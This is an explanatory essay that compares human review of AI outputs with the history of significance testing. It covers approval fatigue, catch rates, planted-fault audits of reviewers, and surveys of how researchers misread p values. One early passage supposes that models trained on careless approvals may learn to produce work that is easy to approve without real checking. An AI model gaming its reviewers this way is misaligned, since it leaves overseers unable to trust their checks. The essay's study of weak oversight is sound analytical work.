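# When human checking of AI outputs becomes a ritual: lessons from significance testing

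## What makes a check real, and what makes it a ritual

Laws and company policies often make people responsible for checking what AI systems produce. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and chatbot makers tell users to double-check important answers, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). These checks can catch errors, but they can also become steps that people go through without testing anything. The same thing has long happened in science with the significance test, a routine calculation researchers use to judge how well their data fit the assumption that only chance is at work.

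Claude Code, a tool from Anthropic, lets an AI model write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running a command. A programmer might approve forty prompts in an afternoon, for commands that list a folder, run tests or install a package, and find that all forty were fine. The next prompt looks much like the others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of such prompts, and that 13.6% of paid testers stopped the one dangerous command planted among theirs. Anthropic has since made an automatic filter the default on most of its subscription plans.

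### What human oversight covers

Answering permission prompts is one small part of human checking. Mitchell and colleagues use "human in the loop" for anyone who gives a system feedback, validates its output, makes decisions within its operation or labels data for it. That includes an engineer who reads AI-written code before it ships, an analyst who compares a generated report with its sources, and an official who signs a decision that a model drafted. It also includes raters who score a model's answers so that a developer can train the next version on the scores.

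Training on such scores prolongs the effect of careless approvals. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. They argue that developers who count those approvals as successes will train systems to produce work that is easy to approve without careful checking. They present this as a risk and don't measure how often it happens.

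Reviewers are limited by what they are shown as well as by how carefully they look. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan but cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that carry it out, because the plan doesn't show that detail.

A quick approval can be reasonable, so neither speed alone nor the number of approvals separates a real check from an empty one. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners' habits ranged from careful review to blanket approval, but 69.2% of survey respondents were less likely to let an agent delete files, which is a sensible way to ration attention.

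### A significance test in two throws of a die

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who has written for decades about how researchers misuse significance tests, gives the example of a possibly loaded die in *Statistical Rituals* (2018). Somebody suspects that the die is loaded, throws it twice and gets two sixes. The *null hypothesis*, the statistical model that the researcher tries to reject, is that the die is fair. In practice the null hypothesis is usually "no difference" or "no correlation". The *p value* is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions behind the calculation are true. The probability of throwing two sixes with a fair die is 1 in 36, so the p value here is about .03.

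Before throwing the die, the tester should have chosen a *significance level*, a cut-off for the p value. The conventional level is 5%, or .05. Since .03 is below that, the tester calls the result statistically significant and rejects the idea that the die is fair.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose a loaded die lands on six half the time. Two throws will then give two sixes one time in four, so this test has a power of 25% and misses the loaded die three times out of four. The tester can't learn this from the p value, and has to state what kind of loading to look for before calculating the power.

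The probability that a die is fair after it throws a double six depends on how common loaded dice are, and the p value of .03 leaves that out. Suppose a box holds 3,600 dice, 36 of them loaded in the way just described, and each die is thrown twice. The 3,564 fair dice will produce about 99 double sixes and the 36 loaded ones about 9. All 108 of these dice have a "significant" p value of .03, but 99 of them, or 92%, are fair, rather than the 3% that a p value of .03 is easily taken to mean.

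*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misreadings. This mistake comes first, and another is the belief that a significant finding has a 5% chance of being wrong. Greenland and colleagues also stress the often forgotten assumption that nobody picked the result because its p value was small. Someone who throws a pair of dice all evening and reports only the one double six can claim p = .03, but has almost no evidence that the dice are loaded.

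A p value isn't the chance that a result will repeat, either. As Gigerenzer notes, rolling two sixes gives no reason to expect two sixes in 97% of further attempts. Wasserstein and Lazar point out in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, that a p value also doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect. With enough data, a trivial effect will produce a tiny p value.

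### What an approval is worth

A person reviewing AI outputs runs a similar test, with "this output is sound" as the null hypothesis. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty items that the reviewer stops, and it corresponds to statistical power. The *approval rate* is the share of all items that the reviewer lets through. Managers can read the approval rate from a log, but they usually can't see the catch rate.

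Suppose 5% of a system's outputs are faulty, and two reviewers each wrongly reject 3% of the sound ones. The careful reviewer catches 90% of the faulty outputs and the careless reviewer catches 10%.

| Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 of them faulty | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs approved | 9,215 | 9,215 |
| Faulty outputs approved | 50 | 450 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 97% |
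| Faulty share of what was approved | 0.5% | 4.7% |

In general, write *f* for the share of outputs that are faulty, *c* for the catch rate and *r* for the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then:

approval rate = (1 − f)(1 − r) + f(1 − c)

faulty share of approved items = f(1 − c) ÷ approval rate

The careless reviewer's approvals are nearly worthless, because 4.7% of the approved outputs are faulty, compared with 5% of all outputs. The two reviewers' approval rates differ by only four points, and that gap is hard to interpret because nobody knows *f* in advance. If a better system had faults in 0.4% of its outputs, the careful reviewer would approve 97% as well. So the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for permission prompts could come from diligent users reviewing very safe commands, or from users who barely look. The planted command is much stronger evidence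 of inattention than the approval rate.

An approval rate can even rise as approvals become less reliable. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, simulated a reviewer who reads five randomly chosen claims in a document and passes it if all five hold up. Half the documents were sound and half contained two false or unsupported claims. With ten claims per document, 61% passed, and 82% of those were sound. With eighty claims per document, 94% passed, but only 53% of those were sound, barely more than the 50% before review. The reviewer never misjudged a claim it read, but its five-claim sample was more likely to miss the errors in longer documents. To keep four in five passing documents sound, the reviewer would have to check five claims out of ten, but forty out of eighty.

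Real reviewers also misjudge what they do read. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. With those rates and the assumed 5% of faults, the formula implies that the experts would approve 88% of items and that 3.2% of the approved items would be faulty. Their check was real but weak. It may have been weaker still in practice, because the experts seldom changed their own ratings after disagreeing with the system.

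An institution's ordinary records don't show any of this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) observes that institutions see, and respond to, only the errors that reviewers detect. In the example above, the careful reviewer's office logs 450 faults and the careless reviewer's office logs 50, so anyone comparing the logs would conclude that the careless reviewer's office had the better AI system.

Planting known errors can distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. If each reviewer's queue contains twenty planted faulty outputs, a careful reviewer should stop about eighteen and a careless one about two. No approval log separates them as clearly. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested automated reviewers this way, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The study did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer that objected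 to everything would have had a perfect catch rate. It is also unclear how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, which is a concern for any test of this kind.

The alternative is to have somebody thoroughly re-examine a sample of approved items for errors that are already there. In a hundred approved outputs, the second reviewer should find, on average, nearly five faults that the careless reviewer missed, or half a fault that the careful one missed. When faults are rare, the sample has to be large. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that 352 consecutive drafts must be checked and found clean to show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below about 0.85%. Planting faults avoids this problem because the tester chooses how many there are.

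### When a check becomes a ritual

A *ritualised check* is one that people still perform and find reassuring, although its outcome depends little on whether the thing they are checking is sound. Both reviewers approve 97% of sound outputs, but the careful one approves 10% of faulty outputs and the careless one approves 90%. A reviewer who approved 97% of faulty outputs too would do no better than one who approved outputs at random. People who still trust the result of such a check because somebody followed the required steps are showing *procedural trust*.

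Some checks become rituals simply because reviewers have too little time. *Flow-by-Flow* states that a substantive review requires the number of items multiplied by the minutes needed for each not to exceed the minutes available. A reviewer with an eight-hour day and 200 documents that need ten minutes each has about a quarter of the necessary time, whatever the review policy is. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications of language models, distinguishes substantive review from "ceremonial" review and reports repeated warnings in the literature that overload and fluent output turn the first into the second.

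Reviewers are poor judges of whether their own checking is real or a ritual. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured oversight in three ways: how thorough and confident people felt, what they visibly did, and whether they fixed a defect the researchers had planted. The 36 participants worked on Python tasks with a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied automatic tests did not reveal, and participants fixed 28 of them. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Visible activity was also a poor guide to whether the defect had been fixed. Participants spent more of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed it, possibly because they were reading.

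So a check has to be judged by the defects that get fixed, not by how diligent the checker feels. Similarly, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that a team that adds a human approval step to its product doesn't know whether the step works until the team tests it.

The word "ritual" comes from Gigerenzer's account of statistics. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Mindless statistics*, gave the name "null ritual" to the habit of testing "no effect" at 5%, always and without stating one's own hypothesis. He later listed four marks that this habit shares with social rites:

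- special numbers or colours, here the 5% level
- repetition of the same action
- fear of punishment for stopping, in this case by editors or advisers
- wishful thinking, above all about what a p value means

Two of the marks, repetition and wishful thinking, are easy to find in AI review. Prompt forty-one is an example of the first, and the confident programmers who missed their defects come close to the second. Fear of punishment is plausible wherever a policy requires a signature. It's harder to name an equivalent of the 5% level, although a green tick from an automatic test may play a similar part. The marks are best treated as warning signs, because a check can have them and still work. A pharmacist who counts every prescription twice repeats a fixed action and may well fear a reprimand for skipping it, but the second count can still catch mistakes. The only way to tell whether it does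 is to measure its catch rate.

### Why significance testing is a useful record

Significance testing has a much longer history of problems than human review of AI agents' output, which is a few years old at most. Gigerenzer reports that few psychology articles used a significance test before 1940, and that by 1955–56 more than 80% of the articles in four leading journals did. Critics have objected to the practice for most of the time since. When the American Statistical Association published its guidance, Wasserstein and Lazar wrote that nothing in it was new and that statisticians had been sounding the alarm for decades "to little avail".

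Researchers also studied what happened after the reforms. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has advised authors since 1988 not to rely solely on p values, and *The null hypothesis significance test in health sciences research (1995-2006)* examined what health researchers did afterwards. Gigerenzer cites a study that found little change in psychologists' behaviour after their association's publication manual recommended alternatives in 2001. For AI review, there is almost no evidence yet on what a profession does after being told that its check is faulty.

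Researchers usually hope to reject the null hypothesis, because journals favor significant results, whereas a reviewer approves an AI output when they find no fault in it. Empty checks therefore lead to false discoveries in journals but to missed faults in AI outputs, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. AI review is also easier to evaluate, because people can plant faults in the outputs and measure directly how many of them reviewers catch. Reformers of statistics mostly lacked this option, since nobody can look up whether a psychological effect is real, and they often had to settle for counting what authors reported.

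## The historical record of how significance testing became a fixed routine

Psychologists ran experiments for decades without significance tests. Around 1925, a typical article in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology* described a few individuals in detail, usually graduate students or staff members with doctorates. It gave averages, measures of spread and whatever other summaries suited the problem. This account comes from Gigerenzer, a severe critic of the routine testing that followed.

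In the 1930s, American psychologists began to compare groups and had to decide whether a difference between two averages was real. They mostly used judgement, based on the size of the difference, the error in the measurements and the results of earlier studies. Some also used the critical ratio, which is the observed difference divided by its standard deviation. Gigerenzer quotes the maxim "A critical ratio of three, or no Ph.D.", so at least some students faced a fixed threshold before significance tests came into use.

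Pavlov worked out the principles of conditioning, and Köhler the laws of perception, without p values. Gigerenzer cites these and other classics as evidence that psychology didn't need significance testing. They show that good researchers could manage without it, but a list of successes leaves out the false findings that researchers' judgement must also have let through.

### Fisher's test of one hypothesis

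The British statistician Ronald Fisher brought statistical inference into experiments in agriculture and genetics in the 1920s. In his method, the researcher states one null hypothesis and reports the exact p value. Fisher used "null" to mean the hypothesis the researcher tries to nullify, which need not be "no effect". If a clinic claims its programme cuts smoking by five cigarettes a day, a researcher can take that reduction as the null hypothesis and check whether the patients' records fit it.

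A researcher using Fisher's method doesn't specify an alternative hypothesis and so can't calculate the test's power. Fisher thought power calculations belonged in factories, where managers weigh one cost against another, and not in scientific research.

Fisher's method still required a lot of judgement. The researcher had to choose a null hypothesis worth testing and a suitable statistic, then interpret the p value in light of everything else known about the problem. By the 1950s he regarded the procedure as a primitive tool for problems about which the researcher knows very little.

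Fisher also treated a significant result as a reason to run the experiment again. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 1926 article in which he accepted a fact as established only if a well-designed experiment "rarely fails" to reach significance. The post explains why this approach made sense in farming. If somebody wrongly reported that a treatment raised yields, others would soon try it and find out, whereas a useful treatment that nobody followed up might be lost.

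### Neyman and Pearson's choice between two hypotheses

The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman and the British statistician Egon Pearson thought it made little sense to test a hypothesis without a stated alternative. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they treated a test as a rule of behaviour that should keep its user from being wrong too often in the long run. The user can wrongly reject the hypothesis when it is true (a Type I error, or false alarm) or keep it when the alternative is true (a Type II error, or miss). Before collecting data, the researcher states both hypotheses, decides how often each error is tolerable given how serious it would be, and calculates how many observations are needed.

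Gigerenzer illustrates this with a manufacturer of metal plates for medical instruments. The plates should average 8 mm across, and an average of 10 mm would endanger patients. A false alarm costs her a halt in production, while a miss could injure someone, so she puts up with many more false alarms than misses. Suppose she accepts a false alarm on 10% of good days and a miss on 0.1% of bad ones, and that individual plates vary with a standard deviation of 2 mm. On a normal curve, the points that cut off 10% and 0.1% lie 1.28 and 3.09 standard deviations from the centre. The number of plates to measure each day is then

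((1.28 + 3.09) × 2 ÷ (10 − 8))² ≈ 19.1

which she rounds up to 20. She stops production whenever the average of the 20 plates exceeds about 8.57 mm. Stopping doesn't commit her to believing that anything is wrong, and on most of the days when she stops, nothing may be.

Now suppose she sets the false alarm rate at 5% because everyone does, and measures five plates because five are easy to measure. She will miss 28% of the dangerous days, and she won't know it unless she calculates the miss rate, which isn't part of the custom.

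Reviewing AI outputs is much closer to the plate factory than to Fisher's search for truth, because the reviewer has to act on each item and both kinds of mistake have consequences. An organisation that followed Neyman and Pearson would first decide what share of faulty outputs it could tolerate letting through, then work out how much reading that required.

Fisher and Neyman came to detest each other's theories. Fisher called Neyman's position "childish". Neyman replied that some of Fisher's tests were "worse than useless" because their power was lower than their significance level, so they would reject a true null hypothesis more often than a false one. *R.A. Fisher* (2019) reproduces summaries of their exchange in 1955 and 1956. Fisher attacked "errors of the second kind" and said that such phrases had misled mathematicians who had no contact with the natural sciences. Neyman answered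 that a purely probabilistic theory of tests was impossible without alternative hypotheses and both kinds of error.

### How the textbooks merged the two theories

Fisher's methods reached American researchers partly through the statistician George Snedecor, whose *Statistical Methods* came out in 1937. Psychologists then wrote their own textbooks, leaving out the agricultural examples and most of the mathematics. The most widely read was probably *Fundamental Statistics in Psychology and Education* (1942) by J. P. Guilford, a psychologist at the University of Southern California.

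Guilford's book made a serious mistake from the start by using phrases about the probability of the hypothesis and the probability of the data interchangeably. *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) quotes him as telling readers that if a test comes out one way, "the hypothesis is probably correct". The example of the 3,600 dice showed how much the two probabilities can differ. Later surveys found the same confusion among people who taught statistics.

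Neyman and Pearson's theory became widely known after the Second World War, and textbook writers had to decide how to handle the disagreement. A few taught both theories. Most combined pieces of each and presented the result as "statistics", without saying that its parts came from people who disagreed. The index of the 1965 edition of Guilford's book lists about 100 authors but not Neyman or Pearson, so a student who noticed a contradiction in the text couldn't find their names there.

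### The three steps and the judgement each removed

Gigerenzer's "null ritual" is the core of this merged theory. It goes as follows:

1. Take "no difference" or "no correlation" as the null hypothesis, and don't state what your own hypothesis predicts.
2. Reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, and if the result is significant, accept your own hypothesis. Report p < .05, p < .01 or p < .001, whichever the result meets.
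3. Always do this.

The first step lets researchers avoid deciding what they expect to find and how large an effect would matter. Neyman and Pearson would have objected, because nobody can calculate the miss rate without stating a second hypothesis. Fisher did test a single hypothesis, but he expected the researcher to choose it. In the smoking example, the ritual would test against zero instead of the clinic's claim of five cigarettes, so a programme that cut smoking by only half a cigarette a day could pass.

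The second step removes the decision about how strict to be. In Neyman and Pearson's theory, that decision depends on how serious each of the two errors would be, and they wrote that their tests should be "used with discretion and understanding". Fisher wrote in 1956 that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" for all circumstances. Neither side supports rounding p values to the nearest convenient threshold. If the plate manufacturer has set her false-alarm rate at 10%, one day's average that gives p = .001 doesn't lower that rate, because the rate is a property of her rule.

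Fisher bears some responsibility for the 5% threshold, though. Cowles and Davis (1982) trace it to his *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), where he called it a "convenient" limit for judging whether a deviation is significant. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), he described 5% as the usual standard and said experimenters were prepared to ignore results that fell short of it. The second book was more influential in the social sciences, and he changed his mind only some twenty years after it. Textbook writers who taught a fixed 5% were following what he had written, but they dropped his demand for repeated success.

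With the third step, the researcher no longer asks whether a test is needed or whether its assumptions hold. Both camps rejected this and accused each other of it. Pearson wrote in 1962 that he and Neyman had deliberately left "a gap for the exercise of a more intuitive process of personal judgment". Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a student whose two groups had exactly the same average. He thought that just saying this would be unscientific, so he ran a significance test and reported in his thesis that the averages did not differ significantly.

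### Who wanted an automatic test

Many people had reasons to want a test that needed no judgement. In the 1930s, a key source of funding for American psychology was educational administrators, who wanted to know whether a new teaching method raised average performance. Psychologists compared groups to answer this, and then needed to defend the claim that a difference was real. Fisher's method looked like an objective way to tell a cause from chance.

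The pattern of adoption fits this explanation. The first psychologists to take up the test worked mostly in educational psychology and parapsychology, while those who studied perception resisted it for years. German professors felt little pressure to prove they were useful to schools, and they adopted the test only after the Second World War, when their field was absorbing American psychology. But they might have changed late for other reasons, such as having less contact with Fisher's work.

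Textbook publishers wanted a single method. The psychologist William Hays's widely read textbook had a chapter on Bayesian statistics, which calculates the probability of a hypothesis, but he later removed it. He told Gigerenzer that his publisher had pressed him for a cookbook with no hint of alternatives. Hays also believed that many researchers cared only about getting their papers published. This is one author's explanation, reported by a critic of the routine that resulted, but it matches the textbooks that publishers went on selling.

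Journal editors made the test hard to avoid. Arthur Melton, who edited the *Journal of Experimental Psychology* for twelve years, wrote in 1962 that he had been strongly reluctant to publish a main result that was significant only at the 5% level. He wanted stronger evidence and thought a smaller p value measured it. B. F. Skinner's followers, who studied individual animals closely, had to found their own journal to publish such work. By 1974 the American Psychological Association's publication manual advised authors, "Treat the result section like an income tax return," and told them to attribute a result that narrowly missed significance to chance.

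Significance testing became routine within about fifteen years. Theodore Sterling reported in 1959 that more than 80% of the articles in four leading journals in 1955–56 used significance tests, and that almost all of those articles reported a significant result. He also looked for replications and found none among the 362 articles.

So many successes should have worried readers. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen calculated that experiments in one major journal had, on average, about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. If every effect tested had been real and of that size, only about half the tests should have reached significance. Unless the true effects are much larger, journals that print almost nothing but significant results must be leaving out failures or printing results that researchers manipulated to reach significance.

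### The critics of the 1960s

Detailed criticism appeared in psychologists' own journals less than twenty years after Guilford's first edition. Rozeboom wrote in *The Fallacy of the Null-Hypothesis Significance Test* (1960) of the "tribal rituals for data-processing" that graduate courses passed on. His main example is an invented student, Igor Hopewell, who has to choose between two theories of learning. The established theory predicts that a training method has no effect, and the rival theory predicts a 10-point improvement. Hopewell finds an improvement of 8.5 points, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in that figure) of 5.

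The test rejects "no effect" only if the improvement exceeds 10.45 points. His result is below that, so he reports support for the established theory. He then notices that he could have used the rival theory's prediction of 10 points as the null hypothesis. His result is only 1.5 points from that prediction, so he would have reported support for the rival. His conclusion depends on which theory he happened to choose as the null, even though the data are much closer to the rival's prediction.

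Rozeboom recommended reporting a confidence interval, which usually contains every value the test would not reject. Hopewell's 95% interval runs from about −2 to 19 points. It includes both 0 and 10, so a reader can see that the experiment hasn't settled the question.

He offered two reasons why the test had reached its "current ritualistic status". An approved procedure relieves researchers' insecurity about method, and the p value calculated along the way is useful enough that they don't notice they are ignoring the test's official verdict. He argued that no sensible scientist gives up a hypothesis because of one experiment, or sees much difference between p = .04 and p = .06. If he was right, the routine did less harm in researchers' private thinking than in the journals, where editors took the verdict seriously.

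Critics also questioned the null hypothesis itself. Nunnally (1960) noted that with 700 people a correlation of .08, too small to matter for most purposes, is significant, and that with enough data researchers will generally reject "no correlation". Bakan (1966), in *The Test of Significance in Psychological Research*, used test scores from about 60,000 people across the United States to compare people east of the Mississippi with those west of it, and people in Maine with everyone else. Every difference was significant. If "no difference" is nearly always false, rejecting it mainly shows that the sample was large.

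Bakan blamed the misuse of significance tests on a wish for what he called "automaticity of inference", rather than on ignorance or laziness. Graduate schools insisted on statistical training, and there was already a literature on misuse. But researchers could run the test and treat it, rather than themselves, as responsible for the conclusion and for the risk of being wrong. People who rely on a required human sign-off may be doing something similar, since the signature gives everyone else a reason to stop worrying.

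Bakan also saw how easily a researcher could bend the procedure, for example by waiting until the data were in to choose a test that looks for a difference in only one direction, which is easier to pass. He asked whether psychologists would need a central registry of such decisions. An eminent colleague had suggested mailing oneself a letter, so that the postmark would prove the choice came before the data. Preregistration, the public recording of plans before anyone sees the data, later put this idea into practice. Bakan mentioned the idea as a sign of how awkward the problem had become, and preferred Bayesian methods.

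Meehl (1967) showed in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that better experiments could make significance testing a weaker test of psychological theories. A physicist's theory usually predicts a particular value, so more precise measurement makes it easier to find the theory wrong. A psychologist's theory usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another. If there is always some difference between the groups, a worthless theory will predict its direction correctly about half the time, and a precise enough experiment will detect it. The worthless theory's chance of passing the test therefore rises towards 50% as the experiment becomes more precise.

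Suppose that all true differences between groups are a tenth of a standard deviation, and that a worthless theory predicts their direction no better than chance. A test for a difference in the predicted direction at the 5% level will give a significant result about 6% of the time with 20 people per group, and half the time with 5,000.

Meehl had data supporting the premise. He and David Lykken were analysing answers from more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors on 45 topics, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and 91% of the possible pairs of topics were significantly related. He admitted that the argument was less convincing for experiments that randomly assign people to groups, where a difference of exactly zero is more plausible, but he thought it still held.

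Psychologists had ready access to these criticisms. Rozeboom and Bakan published in *Psychological Bulletin*, and Bakan described his argument as what "everybody knows". Meehl, a former president of the American Psychological Association, complained that Rozeboom's paper had received far less attention than it deserved, and wondered about a "conspiracy of silence". Even statisticians who admire these papers can miss what is in them. *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, admits to having overlooked Meehl's central point, which he had put in italics in the first paragraph. According to Gigerenzer, close to 100% of psychology articles today use significance tests.

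### Whether the test is to blame

In *Gigerenzer at the PSA* (2016), a response to one of Gigerenzer's talks, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo disputes an important part of his account, the claim that Fisher's ideas and those of Neyman and Pearson form an inconsistent hybrid. She thinks that critics exaggerate the differences, and that people who think about tests only in terms of the dispute between Fisher and Neyman and Pearson overlook the tests' correct uses. Fisher, who invented the method, warned against relying on an isolated significant result, so researchers who do so are ignoring his advice. In Mayo's view, a small p value is good evidence of an effect even when the test had low power, if the researcher didn't get it by trying many analyses and reporting the best one.

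Some early documents support her view of how the theories relate. In *Referee's report by Ronald Aylmer Fisher*, Fisher (1932) recommended Neyman and Pearson's paper to the Royal Society and called it "a considerable advance". Pearson wrote in 1955 that the sudden change of outlook Fisher described had not happened. The men's personal hostility may have made their theories look further apart than they were.

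A careful statistician can use both theories together, as Mayo argues, but the textbook version is still flawed because it dropped the stated alternative and the planned miss rate. Not all the early critics opposed testing. Bakan said that the test was useful in its place but had been relied on too heavily.

Mayo also doubts that researchers would return to good practice if they stopped believing in the ritual, and suspects that in some fields performing it is enough to succeed. Likewise, if people neglect a poor check because their employer rewards speed, they will probably neglect whatever replaces it.

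In a comment on Mayo's post, Christian Hennig guessed at how the decline happened. He suggested that the first users understood the methods and had some success with them, which turned the methods into recipes that later users learned without the understanding. AI review could go the same way if the engineers who know a system's typical faults hand the job to people who have only a checklist. In psychology, any period when users really understood the methods must have been short, since Guilford's readers were already learning the wrong meaning of a significant result in 1942.

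## Surveys of what people think a passed check proves

Psychologists kept using significance tests for decades after their own journals had published the case against them. Gigerenzer describes two possible explanations. Under the strategic-game hypothesis, researchers know how little a significant result proves, but they supply such results because journals and hiring committees reward them. Under the statistical-ritual hypothesis, researchers believe that passing the test proves a great deal. Gigerenzer accepts that incentives matter but argues that they can't fully explain why the tests persisted.

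The choice between them affects the remedy. A statistics course won't change the behaviour of someone who already understands the test and uses it to get published, and new rewards may not help someone who sincerely thinks that p = .01 has settled the question. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) similarly distinguishes analysts who can't find the truth from analysts under pressure to report something else. It notes that work on publication bias and p-hacking (trying analyses until one comes out significant) tends to assume that researchers in top journals are able enough and that the problem is pressure.

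Surveys can test that assumption. Gigerenzer reasons that people who are merely playing the game would still understand what a p value means, and would design experiments with a good chance of reaching significance. He expects people who believe in the ritual to overrate the p value and neglect statistical power, because none of the ritual's three steps involves power.

### Quizzes about p values

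Michael Oakes gave what seems to be the first such quiz to 70 British lecturers, research fellows and postgraduates. He published the results in 1986. He described an experiment that compared a treated group with a control group and got p = .01, listed six statements, and asked which of them followed logically. None did, and the instructions warned that this was possible. Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, gave the same six statements to psychologists and students at German universities.

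| False statement about a result with p = .01 | British academics (70) | German statistics teachers (30) | Other German academics (39) | German students (44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The null hypothesis is certainly false | 1% | 10% | 15% | 34% |
| We know the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 36% | 17% | 26% | 32% |
| The researcher's own hypothesis is certainly true | 6% | 10% | 13% | 20% |
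| We can deduce the probability that the researcher's hypothesis is true | 66% | 33% | 33% | 59% |
| We know the probability that rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake | 86% | 73% | 67% | 68% |
| Repeats of the experiment would be significant 99% of the time | 60% | 37% | 49% | 41% |
| Accepted at least one of the six | 97% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

Few of the academics thought the test gave certainty, but most thought it gave the probability of being wrong. That is the fifth statement, and it was the most popular in every group. In the box of 3,600 dice, the probability of being wrong was 92% when the p value was .03.

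The students had all passed two statistics courses. Their 30 teachers knew something about p values, but not enough to teach them safely. Only six of the teachers got every answer right. That is a strict standard, though, and on average the teachers accepted 1.9 of the six false statements, fewer than the three expected from random guessing.

The sixth statement matters most for Gigerenzer's argument, because a researcher who believes it has no reason to repeat an experiment. He calls this belief the replication delusion. He pooled surveys of 839 academic psychologists and found that 20% of those who taught statistics or methods held it, compared with 39% of the others.

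An experiment with 50% power that gives a significant result shows why it's wrong. If the effect is real and as large as the researcher assumed, an exact repeat will be significant half the time. If there is no effect, it will be significant 5% of the time. Both figures are far below 95%. If half of the hypotheses that researchers test this way are true, about 91% of the significant results will reflect real effects, but only 46% of exact repeats of those results will be significant. Even a researcher who gets p = .01 and assumes that the true effect is as large as the observed one should expect about 73% of repeats to be significant, not 99%.

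Some psychologists learned the mistake from their textbooks. Even Nunnally, who had criticized significance testing in 1960, told students in a 1975 textbook that a result at the 5% level gave odds of "95 out of 100" that the difference would hold up in future studies. Melton, the editor who wanted results stronger than the 5% level, also thought the significance level measured how repeatable a result was.

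The pooled figures are rough because they combine answers to different questions. The 39% includes 118 Dutch researchers who answered a question about confidence intervals instead of p values, and without them it drops to about 35%. Gigerenzer also reports the delusion among 66% of 991 students, but all except 44 of those students answered the question about intervals. The 66% is also weak evidence about what courses in statistical inference teach, because 755 of the students were first-years who hadn't taken one.

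Low response rates are another weakness. One team got replies from only 10.3% of the psychologists it contacted in Spain and 7% of those in Italy and Chile. Gigerenzer suspects that people with better statistical training were more likely to reply, which would make the true error rates higher. The survey with the lowest response rate found the fewest errors, which fits his suspicion, but it also covered different countries.

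### Doctors and confidence intervals

Doctors do no better. Westover, Westover and Bianchi (2011), in *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning*, asked physicians at American teaching hospitals what a drug study has shown if its p value is below .05. The options were that the null hypothesis is false or probably false, that the alternative is true or probably true, two combinations of these, and "none of the above". The correct answer was "none of the above", which accounted for 12 of the 190 answers they tabulate, so 94% were wrong.

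That percentage overstates how wrong the physicians were. About 86% chose an answer with "probably" in it, and only 7% claimed certainty. As with the dice, the right answer depends on how plausible the drug was beforehand, but "probably" will often be correct for a reasonably promising drug in a well-run trial. These physicians left out a step in the reasoning, which is a much smaller error than believing a repeat would succeed 99% of the time.

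A much larger survey avoids both the vague wording and the low response rates. According to Gigerenzer, 4,713 of 4,961 American residents in obstetrics and gynaecology answered a survey that asked whether the p value is the probability that the null hypothesis is correct. About 46% said yes, 42% said no, and the rest gave no answer. In the same survey, 71% rated their statistical literacy as adequate or excellent. Many residents must therefore have been wrong about the p value while thinking they knew enough statistics.

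Training seems to help somewhat. In a 1987 Danish survey, 13% of a random sample of doctors picked the right meaning of a significant result, compared with 39% of participants in a postgraduate course on research methods. The doctors who signed up for the course may already have known more.

Rozeboom had recommended confidence intervals as a more informative replacement for the test, but people misread those too. A method for calculating 95% confidence intervals gives a different interval each time an experiment is repeated, and 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. The 95% describes the method rather than any one interval. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues adapted Oakes's quiz to test whether researchers and students understood this. Both groups typically accepted three or four of the six statements, all of which were false, and only 3% of the 118 researchers rejected all six.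 In *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals*, a post on a statistics blog, Hoekstra says that the researchers knew almost as little as students who had never taken a course in inference.

The wording of that quiz is open to dispute. According to one statement, the true mean would fall between two given numbers in 95% of repeats. This is false because the two numbers came from one sample and don't change, but a reader could easily take it as a loose description of the method, and that description would be correct. Miller and Ulrich raised this kind of objection, and Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) defended their original conclusion in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. The objection is much weaker against the p value quizzes, since no charitable reading makes a 99% chance of replication correct.

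Published articles contain similar mistakes, so trick questions aren't the only cause. *The null hypothesis significance test in health sciences research (1995-2006)* found ambiguous or incorrect references to significance in about 80% of papers from 1995–96 and 70% of those from 2005–06. Gigerenzer cites a review of sixty years of the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, which found that 38% of articles treated a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect.

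The quizzes clearly refute the idea that most researchers understand the test and cynically exploit it, but they don't show that mistaken beliefs about the test keep it in use. A researcher who needs a p value below .05 to get a job can use the test without understanding it, and has little reason to find out what the p value means. Most of the academics in Gigerenzer's pooled figures rejected the replication delusion, so it can't be the only reason they so rarely repeated experiments.

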